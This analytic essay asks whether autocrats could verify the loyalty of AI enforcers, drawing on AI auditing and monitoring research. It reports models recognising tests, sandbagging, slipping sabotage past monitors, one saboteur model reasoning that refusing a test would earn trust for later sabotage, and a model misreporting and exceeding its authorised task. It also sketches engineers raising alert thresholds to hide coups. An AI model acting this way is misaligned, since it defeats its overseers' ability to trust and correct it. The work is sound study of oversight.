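A developer can test a model in situations like the ones it will face, but the results may be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The clues can be simple, such as files that are too tidy, invented names, or an opportunity to misbehave that is too convenient. The model doesn't have to be trying to deceive its testers. If its developer rewarded careful behaviour in artificial-looking situations, it may have learned to be careful in those situations and not necessarily in real ones.

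Suppose the ministry puts its model through 1,000 simulated coups and the model obeys the president in all of them. If these were a fair sample of real coups, the ministry could be 95 per cent confident that the model would fail in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of real ones. But if the model recognises 90 per cent of the simulations and always obeys in those, only the other 100 tests show how it behaves when it takes a coup to be real, and the upper limit rises to about 3 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, only ten useful tests remain and the limit is about 26 per cent. The ministry can't tell from the results which limit applies, because the model obeys in all 1,000 tests in each case.

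Rulers face a milder version of this problem with people. A security service can test an officer by having someone invite him into a fake plot, and the test works because he can't tell whether the plot is real. Staging a convincing fake coup for a fleet of drones is much harder. It would need fake broadcasts, cut telephone lines and contradictory orders from real ministries, and some of the officers involved might believe it was real and pick a side.

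Evaluation awareness can also make a model more reckless in a real situation, if the model mistakes it for a simulation and assumes that nobody can get hurt. A regime that had trained its drones on thousands of simulated crowds would need to know that the drones could recognise a real one.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies track whether their models recognise tests and that they set thresholds beyond which work on a model must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A developer could then judge how far to trust its test results, but finding that a model often recognises tests wouldn't show what it does when it believes nobody is testing it.

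### Two versions of Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra, with evidence that it behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's work with Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also did better in tests of whether it respected security limits and stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

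Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to The Free Press Journal, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name.

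This decision is partly reassuring because OpenAI found the fault before release and gave up a product launch over it, which makes its account more believable than a claim that all was well. But although a few bad results are enough to establish a fault, a developer can't prove through testing that a model will never overstep. The episode also suggests that good behaviour in one version doesn't guarantee it in the next, so a ruler who accepts updates would need a new assurance each time.

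The reason for the fault should worry him too. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A ruler wants persistent enforcers because human ones sometimes shirk. He may find it hard to get machines that never give up on an order but still stay within its limits.

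### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers call this text a chain of thought and use other AI systems to search it for signs of bad intentions. A model that writes that it plans to cheat is easy to catch. If this text were always complete and honest, a developer who read it could almost vouch for the model.

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less useful for this than Sol's. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes get certain acts of sabotage past the company's monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking text. The company concluded that developers need ways to audit models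 besides reading their reasoning.

eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* asked what happens when a model becomes more capable while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor. One consequence is that good results become harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each commit 100 serious violations. A monitor catches 90 of the older model's violations but only 45 of the newer one's, because the newer one writes less about what it is doing. The number of flags has halved, though the behaviour hasn't changed.

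This probably doesn't explain away the improvement OpenAI reported. Its other tests also favoured GPT-6 Astra, and the evasion appeared largely when researchers told the model to evade. That last point is reassuring for most customers, but much less so for a ruler who fears that somebody will tell his machines to hide a plot from him.

Developers can also damage this source of evidence by accident. If a grader penalizes a model for mentioning a forbidden plan in its reasoning, the model may learn to carry out the plan without mentioning it. OpenAI's September proposals therefore included hiding the reasoning from automated graders, The Indian Express reported. A security ministry fine-tuning its own model would be tempted to penalize any disloyal thought in the reasoning.

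OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on a proposal by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The two men called for limits on systems whose abilities go far beyond what people can understand, arguing that even a fully aligned one, meaning one that behaves as people intend, could slip out of human control. A ruler who chose the most capable enforcers available would therefore be choosing those their developers could say least about.

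### What a safety case could offer

Developers can say something useful about a model's risks without understanding it completely. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators face a similar difficulty and have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An engineer breaks a broad claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each and explains why the system would stay safe if part of it failed.

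In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. By November OpenAI had made safety cases part of its own process.

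Such a case can depend heavily on things other than the model's disposition. In its November account of its safeguards, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so during research it relies heavily on isolating its models. It cuts the computers off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors models in most settings, so that if one safeguard fails, another may stop the harm.

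A ruler could use only part of this argument. OpenAI can keep a model in training away from anything it might damage, but a machine enforcer is useless without weapons, or at least the authority to send armed men. In OpenAI's own account, the argument relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system as a model gains access to the world. The ruler would therefore depend most on the part that developers find hardest to support.

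Monitoring would not fully replace isolation either. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI designed its system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. OpenAI's September guidelines also called for urgent alerts that pause a training run automatically. A pause would only delay a company's work, but it could get a ruler killed if plotters were already in the palace. Anyone able to trigger a false alarm could also switch off his guard.

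Developers' formal risk ratings are of limited help in judging a model's loyalty. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking, "Critical", because with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A developer can demonstrate this ability by having the model use it, but loyalty is harder to demonstrate because it concerns what the model would refuse to do, including in circumstances that have never arisen.

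Even so, a ruler might reasonably accept an imperfect assurance. No one could vouch for his generals either, and a model that failed him in one crisis out of fifty might be safer than they were. But nobody can yet support a figure like one in fifty. OpenAI can say how often a model misbehaved across 54,000 coding tasks, because the tasks were numerous and similar to later ones. Coups are rare and differ from one another, and the people planning one will try to create a situation that the developer did not think of. The outside evaluators whom OpenAI admitted in November may improve the evidence, but there have been no coups against machine-guarded rulers for them to study.

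### Loyal to whom?

Showing that a model has a given disposition is difficult, and the developer also needs the ruler to say which disposition he wants. "Loyal" is too vague, because a machine could be loyal to the man, to the office he holds or to the party that put him there, and these loyalties diverge only when somebody challenges him.

In August 1991 the Soviet vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, announced that Mikhail Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that he was now acting president. Gorbachev was healthy, but in Crimea with his telephones cut off. The defence minister and the head of the KGB were in the plot. Machines built to obey Gorbachev personally would have received no orders from him. Those built to obey the president would have had to determine whether Yanayev now held the office, and those built to follow the chain of command would have joined the plotters' tanks in Moscow.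 The human soldiers hesitated, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Loyalty to a party is no clearer. In June 1957 most of the Soviet party's Presidium, its top committee, tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev as leader. He insisted that only the larger Central Committee could do that. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, used military aircraft to help bring its members to Moscow, and they kept Khrushchev in his job. Each committee could claim to speak for the party, so a machine ordered to obey the party would have had to determine which committee outranked the other while the politicians themselves were fighting over that question.

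When a ruler dies, a machine loyal only to him would have no master or would keep enforcing his last orders. He could name an heir for it to obey, but this raises what political scientists call the crown-prince problem, in which a strong successor with a guaranteed claim has a motive to hasten the succession. An heir must worry that human guards will avenge the old ruler or back a rival, but he has less to fear if everyone knows that the machines will obey him as soon as the ruler dies.

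A ruler may also give orders that would harm him, because he is drunk, badly informed or under threat. A machine that follows his words exactly would obey those orders, and a machine fooled by a forged copy of his voice would obey the forger. A machine that serves his interests instead would sometimes have to decide to refuse him, which gives it the same discretion that made the clever vizier dangerous.

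A ruler could answer all these questions in advance, but he would have to tell engineers who inherits power, which committee prevails in a split, and in what state of mind he should no longer be obeyed. Dictators often keep such matters vague so that no heir or faction gathers support too early. If the ruler refuses to specify them, the trained machine will still do something in each case, but neither he nor the developer will have chosen what it does.

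### Harari on doublespeak and overmighty machines

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that autocracies have particular trouble explaining themselves to machines because they depend on doublespeak, in which official words don't mean what they appear to mean. The Russian constitution guarantees freedom of speech, for example, but Russians have learned from hints, silences and other people's arrests not to rely on it. A machine instructed to uphold the constitution might take the guarantee literally, and its makers can't use fear to teach it otherwise.

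Harari's claim is doubtful if it is about comprehension. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, including satire, propaganda and accounts of life under dictatorship, and they can usually explain what a regime means by its slogans. The claim is more plausible if it is about instructions. Even if a model understands both the official rule and the real one, the regime must still tell it which to follow, and the real one changes with the ruler's mood. The regime would have to supply examples in which the law protects a critic but the correct answer is to arrest him. The engineers who prepared those examples would then have a written record that the law is a sham.

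Harari also warns that the machine itself could become too powerful a subordinate. According to a Deccan Herald review of *Nexus*, a surveillance system built for total control would be so powerful that it could sometimes act against the autocrat's interests. Harari imagines a security system that alerts a dictator that his defence minister is about to kill him and requests permission to strike first. The dictator may die if he refuses, but if he agrees every time, the system decides who stays in his government.

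The system could put him in this position without any ambition of its own. He could lose his ablest or most loyal ministers to a few false alarms. A ruler with several rival agencies could ask another one whether a minister was really plotting, but a ruler who had replaced them all with one system could ask only that system or the people who maintain it.

Human subordinates can grow too powerful as well. Khrushchev owed his survival in 1957 partly to Zhukov, whom he dismissed four months later. He could do so because other officers were willing to accept the dismissal and take over Zhukov's command. A ruler who wanted to remove a machine from the same position would need engineers who could switch it off and something else to guard him while they did.

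## Can a ruler check a model without trusting its makers?

A ruler who won't take a developer's word can have someone else audit the model for faults and hidden aims. How much the auditors learn depends largely on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds. In a black-box audit, the auditors can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. In a white-box audit, they can also examine its weights and internal activity, and fine-tune copies of it. With "outside-the-box" access, they can see the training data and the records of how the developer built the model.

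Auditors with full access to a machine enforcer would usually learn the secrets of both its developer and the interior ministry. The developer owns the original weights and training data, which are among its most valuable trade secrets. The ministry owns the standing instructions and fine-tuning examples, which show whom the regime wants arrested and on whose word.

### Talking to the model

An auditor needs only the developer's permission to use a model in order to question it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least this level of access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system and exposes less of the owner's property than deeper access would. The article also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for a model that can recognise a test, and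 the results cover only the questions the auditor thought to ask.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often questioning a model reveals a hidden behaviour. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not admit to when asked. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary chat, and 58 per cent with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts.

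A ruler would face worse odds than these, since the auditor was told there was something to find and had ten tries at naming it. But the auditor was a small Anthropic model, and a stronger one might do better. Success also varied with how the researchers had trained the models, from an average of 51 per cent on the easiest group to 22 per cent on the hardest, and a ruler wouldn't know which group his own model resembled.

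When Lamerton and Roger tested models with a planted political loyalty, black-box audits rarely found it unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured. Inspecting the training data worked better. A ruler has an advantage over most customers because he usually keeps a list of people he suspects. With 50 suspects, 200 kinds of situation and 20 conversations for each combination, his auditors would need 200,000 conversations, which a state could easily afford to automate. The list of situations is the weak point, since nobody can write a complete one. The list of suspects may also omit whoever the model favours, such as a friendly country's intelligence service or an engineer's relative.

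### Looking inside

While a model works on a text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that looks for a pattern in them. To build one, researchers collect many examples of true and false statements, record the activations that go with each, and train the probe to tell them apart. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. An auditor could then ask a drone's model whether it would obey the defence minister against the president, and check whether its answer looks like a lie from the inside. (A lie here means a statement that conflicts with what the model otherwise treats as true.)

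To do this, the auditor needs either the weights or a service that runs his calculations on them. Casper and colleagues suggest such a service so that a developer can keep its model on its own computers. They warn that the service is hard to design, because some combinations of harmless-looking outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

Probes for lying have a mixed record. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of Britain's AI Security Institute tested several lie detectors on models they had told to lie and on 13 models they had trained to hide something. They averaged the share of lies each detector caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Three detectors that did not read the model's written reasoning scored 81 to 85 per cent on the models told to lie, but only 50 to 65 per cent on those trained to hide something.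 A fourth, which read the reasoning, scored 82 per cent on the latter group, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning gave them away. They also rechecked an earlier study of simple probes, which had reported catching at least 96 per cent of lies with 1 per cent false alarms. After they corrected how the code set the alarm threshold, the share caught fell to 73.2 per cent.

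Four months later Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven models of the same kind and one of their own. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 conversations. They asked each model about a hidden goal it had and others it lacked, and tested whether the probe could tell the false denials from the true ones. They report that the chance of a probe scoring a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer was between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent for five of the eight models, a little over 80 per cent for two, and 63 per cent for the last. Detection clearly improved, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the two studies scored their detectors differently.

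The 63 per cent result matters most for a ruler. Hollinsworth and colleagues give evidence that the probe was working properly, and that the model did not necessarily believe it had a hidden goal at the time. A probe for lies can only detect statements the model believes are false. If a model would side with the defence minister in a coup but does not know this beforehand, it will tell the president that it is loyal, and the probe will classify that answer as honest.

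Another of their models pursued its hidden goal only when serving one class of customer. With the threshold set to allow 2 per cent false alarms, the probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials of the goal to those customers, but flagged only 2 per cent of its denials to anyone else. A peacetime audit could therefore miss a disloyalty that becomes active only in a crisis.

False alarms are the other difficulty. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe that ranked falsified work above honest work almost perfectly, scoring 97.9 per cent on the measure that Hollinsworth and colleagues used. The probe read the activations of a second model as it processed the audited model's records, so an auditor would need only those records. With the threshold set to allow 2 per cent false alarms, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the falsified runs, and at 1 per cent it caught 18.9 per cent. If a fleet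 of drones made 10,000 decisions a day and the stricter threshold performed the same way, officers would have to investigate about 100 false alarms daily and would still miss four in five real cases.

A lie detector would also be harder for a dictatorship to use than for a company. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on models developed in China, which often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. On all but the smallest model, the probes scored at least 98 per cent at telling these falsehoods from truthful answers. If a regime ordered its machines to lie to the public, those lies would constantly set off such a probe, and its auditors would have to separate them from any lies told against the regime.

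Casper and colleagues hope that white-box methods can eventually do more than catch lies. They argue that black-box tests can show that a failure exists, while a thorough understanding of a model's workings could give evidence that one doesn't. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters users according to their politics. If its activations don't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, it probably doesn't. This test works for anything that a model ought to ignore, but not for loyalty. A machine guard has to distinguish the president's orders from the minister's, so a loyal model's activations would show that distinction as clearly as a disloyal one's.

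### Training data and records

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the teams succeeded. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun with AI auditors, which could talk to the model, examine its internal activity and search its training data. A single auditor found the objective 13 per cent of the time. Running many at once and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Anthropic found that the tools for examining internal activity and searching the training data were key to finding the objective.

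In *AuditBench*, by contrast, the white-box tools never beat the best black-box ones. Part of the reason seems to be that the auditor used them badly. Extra information helps only an auditor who can interpret it, and in one case the auditor failed to follow up a strong clue that the model was cheating on coding tests. The tools had turned up signs of the formats used in programming contests, but the auditor went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

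Training data has the advantage that ordinary people can read it. A ministry might fine-tune its drones' model on 5,000 written cases. At two minutes each, a trusted aide with no technical training could read them all in about 170 hours, and he might notice sooner than an engineer that the cases were unusually favourable to a particular general. The developer's original data is far too large to read this way. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used training datasets, so inspection can work. But earlier users had overlooked that material, and dangerous content can go unnoticed for years even in data that anyone may examine.

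The aide would also need records to check that the 5,000 cases in front of him are the ones the engineers used. A full set would include the training code, the settings, earlier versions of the model and the results of internal tests. Casper and colleagues point out that such records let auditors aim their tests at the shortcuts a developer took, and that engineers may take fewer shortcuts if somebody can trace a fault back to them. But the developer writes the records, and even if they look honest, they may describe a different model from the one it delivered.

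An auditor could check a training run without repeating all of it. He would ask for copies of the model saved at intervals during training, repeat a few of the stretches between them, and check that each ends up close to the next saved copy. He would have to decide how much difference to accept. He could also miss interference in the stretches he didn't repeat. If somebody had interfered in one stretch out of 1,000, an auditor who repeated 50 of them would have a 5 per cent chance of including that one. The developer would have to hand over nearly everything it owns for the auditor to do this.

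### What a clean result is worth

A single failed test can expose a disloyal model, but Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Suppose only 40 yes-or-no facts could affect a model's choice, such as whether it is night or whether the president is abroad. These facts can combine in about a trillion ways, so a million tests would cover roughly one in a million combinations.

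Engineers get round this with ordinary machines by assuming that similar situations produce similar behaviour. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 39. The assumption is often reasonable for models too, but someone who wanted a model to act against its owner on one particular occasion would try to make it false.

*AuditBench* gives a rough idea of how much an audit should reassure a ruler. Suppose he thinks that his model has a 5 per cent chance of having a hidden loyalty, that his auditors would find one 58 per cent of the time, and that they never accuse a loyal model. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden loyalty is (0.05 × 0.42) / (0.05 × 0.42 + 0.95), or about 2.2 per cent. If the model is like the hardest group, and the auditors would find the loyalty only 22 per cent of the time, the chance is still about 3.9 per cent.

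However, auditors sometimes accuse loyal models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. A second team had 160 hours of working time to identify the two, and could question the models and probe their activations. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models. In a further 80 hours, when it could also train the models, it judged two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

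Taylor and colleagues say that their set-up represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, which makes it the closest of these experiments to a ruler's predicament. But it tested for hidden ability rather than disloyalty, and it involved one team of auditors and very few models, so it can't establish a failure rate. More encouragingly, training a model on a single correct answer to a test question brought out its hidden ability every time, even when the auditors could not tell that it was hiding any. This worked only when the answer came from the same test, not when the model was trained on other tasks. A ruler who hoped to train away a hidden disloyalty this way would need an example from the kind of crisis in which it would appear.

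A disloyal model can even behave well in a test to gain trust for later sabotage. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, audited three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company's own work. In one test, somebody impersonating a senior employee ordered a model to release another AI system without authorisation. The model rightly refused. In its written reasoning, it had considered whether the request was a test and noted that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. The auditor could read this only because nobody had trained the model to conceal its aims.

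### Rehearsing a contest for power

Auditors can make a test realistic if they have plenty of examples of the real thing. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how often transcripts of simulated coding jobs could pass for real ones. Their starting figure was 4.6 per cent. When they gave the AI auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and codebases to build its tests from, this rose to 32.8 per cent. (The added realism made no significant difference to how often the model cheated, so an unconvincing test is not always a misleading one.)

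A ministry could do the same for curfew patrols, because it would soon have thousands of hours of recordings. But nobody has recordings of armed drones during a coup, so the auditors would have to invent the scenario.

The auditors would also need to know the regime's most dangerous secrets, because a useful test has to reflect which generals the ruler distrusts, where he would flee and who could credibly claim to replace him. The auditors could sell this information, and plotters who obtained the test records would learn which situations had not been tested. If the ruler withholds the information, the auditors can only test his machines against generic coup scenarios.

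The ruler could learn something from small, everyday contests for power. Whenever he dismisses a provincial governor or a police chief, he can see whether the machines stop taking that person's orders. The dismissal is real, which gives the model no reason to treat it as a test. But the ruler is clearly going to win nearly every such contest, so a machine loyal to him and one that obeys the likely winner would both stop obeying the governor at once. They would behave differently only when the outcome was in doubt.

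A ruler also could not learn from failure as aircraft makers do. They study each crash and change the next aircraft, but a ruler who discovers during a coup that his guards serve somebody else is unlikely to stay in power long enough to have them redesigned.

### Who checks the auditors?

A ruler who hires auditors because he can't judge his engineers has to judge the auditors instead. Finding a hidden disposition takes much the same skills as building a model, and few people have them. Anthropic, one of the companies where such people most want to work, wrote that it was nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results. Overlapping authorship also suggests that the field is small. Samuel Marks, who led the 2025 game, also co-wrote *AuditBench* and the studies of the sandbagging game at the AI Security Institute and of Anthropic's audit of its saboteurs.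 In a small country, the only citizens able to audit the drones might be the ones who fine-tuned them.

Deeper access makes auditors more useful but also more dangerous. An auditor who has the model's weights can copy them or look for weaknesses to sell. He can also report that a disloyal model is loyal, or that a loyal one is disloyal so that the ruler shuts down a model that was protecting him. The ruler can't tell which reports are honest because he can't check the model himself.

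AI auditors would ease the shortage, but somebody has to vouch for them too. In Anthropic's test, the AI auditor held about 2,100 conversations with five models, three of them saboteurs, and its summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two, but this was lost when it summarised the conversations. A human researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours. One of the two innocent models also gave a clearly false report when tested as a monitor of another system, although nobody had trained it to misreport.

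Researchers in this field rely heavily on a few companies' models. Sheshadri and colleagues used a Claude model as their auditor, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used Claude models to decide which answers were lies. A foreign ruler who copied these methods as published would be relying on Anthropic to tell him whether his guards were loyal. His requests might also be blocked. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tried Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as monitors through the companies' own services, so many requests were blocked that these models did worse than the best open-weight ones.

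The blog Planned Obsolescence goes further and suggests that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company with a lead of a few months could end up with systems that no other company's AI is good enough to guard against. The public might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". This is a forecast, and the post notes that the leading companies are currently close together. It calls for third parties to verify what the leading company does, but they would also need adequate tools.

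The regress need not go on forever, because some checks are much simpler than what they check. A basic probe is a list of coefficients, and a competent statistician could build one without an AI company's help. Hollinsworth and colleagues have published their training examples, so the statistician could reread any that seemed doubtful. The probe would still detect only lies, and it would miss some of them.

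### Fewer auditors, or rival ones

A ruler might escape the regress by staffing audits from the small circle he already trusts, since auditing a model takes far fewer people than building one. Anthropic's audit supports this up to a point, because one researcher with an AI assistant judged five models in an afternoon. But he does this work for the company's real audits, and the saboteurs weren't trying to hide. Sheshadri and colleagues found that coming up with the right suspicion about a model is hard but checking it is easy, so a loyal relative with a technical degree could probably do the checking.

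Auditors also need less power than engineers. They can work on a copy of the model in a locked room, and a technician can confirm that the file running in the drones is identical to the one they examined. A dishonest auditor could conceal a secret loyalty but couldn't install one, so a plot would need an engineer and either a dishonest auditor or honest ones who missed it. In the earlier example of 30 engineers, each disloyal with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one was disloyal was 26 per cent. Honest auditors who caught 58 per cent of plots would cut the ruler's risk to about 11 per cent. Requiring two engineers to approve every change cut it to 3.6 per cent, so an audit would be a poor substitute for that rule. Using both would cut the risk to about 1.5 per cent.

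The other reply is to divide the work among rivals, as dictators have long done with their security services. If each of three teams independently had a 58 per cent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.42³, or about 93 per cent. Real teams would not be independent, because some loyalties would be hard for every team to find. In *AuditBench*, the AI auditor using ordinary chat identified one behaviour in 60 of 64 attempts and another in only 17. Suppose each team finds 96 per cent of easy loyalties and 20 per cent of hard ones, and half of all loyalties are hard. One team would still find 58 per cent on average, but three would find only about 74 per cent. Using models from several vendors as auditors might reduce the blind spots they share, though many developers train on similar data.

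Rivalry also multiplies false accusations. If each team wrongly condemns a loyal model 30 per cent of the time, at least one of the three will do so 66 per cent of the time, so a ruler who acts on any single accusation will reject most of his loyal models. If he instead rejects a model only when at least two teams condemn it, wrongful rejections fall to about 22 per cent. But he would then catch only about one in ten of the hard cases, which are the kind a clever enemy would give him.

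International inspectors are a variant of the same idea. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, as evidence that outsiders can examine sensitive sites without taking their secrets. But inspectors of a machine police force would have no equivalent of the nuclear material that the agency's inspectors can weigh and measure. They would also see whom the force was built to arrest.

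A ruler can at least test his auditors by slipping models with known faults in among the real ones and counting how many of the faults each team finds, as in the auditing games. He would have to trust whoever prepares those models not to warn the auditors. The method also measures skill much better than honesty. An auditor secretly working for the defence minister would want to keep his job, so he would report every fault he found except the one that favoured the minister.

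## How much power do the engineers gain over the ruler?

Engineers whose work a ruler can't check could bargain with him for money or favours in return for keeping his machines running, or betray him by helping someone else take his place. They need to be hard to replace to bargain well, but betrayal requires access to the machines and a good chance of not getting caught. Evidence that engineers can do one therefore doesn't show that they can do the other.

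### Digital praetorians

*The AI Autocrat* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, makes the fullest case that such engineers would be powerful. It opens in March 2022, when Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe propaganda. Nobody has protested against the war on Russian television since, partly because of tighter security and fear. In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, head of the state network RT, said another reason was that a growing number of its anchors were not real people. She has also said that these anchors need no salary and that the police won't search their homes.

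Gunitsky and Schneier start from the trade-off between loyalty and competence. AI seems to let an autocrat escape it by watching his subordinates more closely, as China tried to do with Zero Trust, or by replacing them with machines. In a separate academic paper, Gunitsky calls these "agency alignment via monitoring" and "agency alignment via substitution". If these methods worked, a ruler could have a capable state without having to fear competent subordinates.

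But somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the machines, and this work is too technical for the ruler to evaluate. He therefore swaps many unreliable subordinates for a much smaller group he understands even less. Gunitsky and Schneier call this group digital praetorians, after the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected Rome's emperors and sometimes removed them. In AD 193 the guard murdered one emperor and auctioned the throne.

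The argument depends on AI systems continuing to need human staff, and on those staff being the ruler's own subjects. Both conditions hold for many of the surveillance systems that regimes run today.

### Control over what the ruler sees

Most of the power that Gunitsky and Schneier describe is control over information. The engineers who maintain a surveillance system decide which threats it flags, what is important enough to pass on, and how to present it. They can also adjust the algorithms that select what to censor and whom to arrest. According to the article, they can make these changes without anyone in the palace noticing.

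An engineer could hide a plot from the ruler by changing one setting. Suppose a system scores intercepted messages from 0 to 100 for signs of a plot and alerts the palace to anything above 80. Two garrison commanders exchange messages that score 83. An engineer who raises the threshold to 85 prevents that alert without deleting anything, and he has a good excuse, because such systems produce far too many false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a pattern they call "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens its controls and then abruptly loosens them, with China as their example. In a regime that changes its settings this often, the engineer's change would look like routine maintenance.

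A ruler who survived a plot that his system gave no warning of might still not know whether his engineers had hidden it from him. Suppose he thinks there was a 2 per cent chance that they would suppress a warning, and that an honestly run system misses 20 per cent of plots. The chance that they hid this one is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2), or about 9 per cent. If an honestly run system missed only 1 per cent of plots, the chance would be about 67 per cent. Engineers who hide a warning are therefore less likely to be suspected when the system often misses plots anyway.

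The engineer who sets the threshold can keep things from the ruler, as spy chiefs always have. But the ruler knows the spy chief as a political figure and watches that person's ambitions, and may never have heard of the engineer.

Simonyan's artificial anchors would give engineers a power that the article's opening story doesn't mention. An engineer who controlled the software behind a network's anchors could have all of them announce that the army had changed sides. Plotters have usually had to storm a studio to make the kind of announcement that Singh describes, and Ovsyannikova reached viewers for only a few seconds before someone dragged her away.

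### A march on the capital

On 23 June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, rebelled against Russia's defence ministry. His men took over an army headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove north towards Moscow. By his own account, the column was 200 kilometres from the city when he accepted a deal and turned it round.

Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky and Schneier imagine a later ruler in his position who relies on software that sorts intercepted messages, recognition systems that filter camera footage and dashboards that summarise regional reports. In their scenario, the engineers who run these systems make a deal with a challenger and then deliberately delay their work.

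Before the march, the engineers could keep the threshold for alerts high, so that the system is less likely to flag the challenger as he buys fuel and sounds out commanders. Once his column is moving, they could let alerts arrive late. At 70 kilometres an hour, the column would travel 210 kilometres during a three-hour delay, about a fifth of the way from Rostov to Moscow. They could also degrade the camera feeds as the column nears a bridge that the army might otherwise block, or let the recognition system fail so that nobody can tell which officers have joined the march.

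The engineers don't have to attack anyone to do this, and each step looks like a fault in an overloaded system. If the challenger seems to be losing, they can restore the feeds and claim to have worked all night to fix them. A general who has sent tanks onto a motorway can't pretend afterwards that he was on the ruler's side. The closest Roman parallel is the fall of Nero in AD 68, when the guard abandoned him for a rival without needing to kill him.

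The real mutiny gives this scenario only limited support. Prigozhin announced his intentions on social media and his men appeared on video in the middle of Rostov, so faulty dashboards would have hidden little. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported, citing Ukrainian and other European security officials, that Russia's security services had warned Putin at least two or three days in advance. Those officials were not neutral, but if they were right, Putin was warned and failed to act. Russian aircraft attacked the column, and Wagner shot several of them down. Few troops on the ground tried to stop the column, and better information would not have made them fight.

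Engineers would have more power over the ruler if machines also did the fighting. If armed drones guarded the road to Moscow, the people who could delay an alert might also be able to delay the drones.

### Russia's programmers

Gunitsky and Schneier cite Russia in 2022 as evidence that regimes already know how much they need such people. When many technology workers began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine, the Kremlin responded with benefits.

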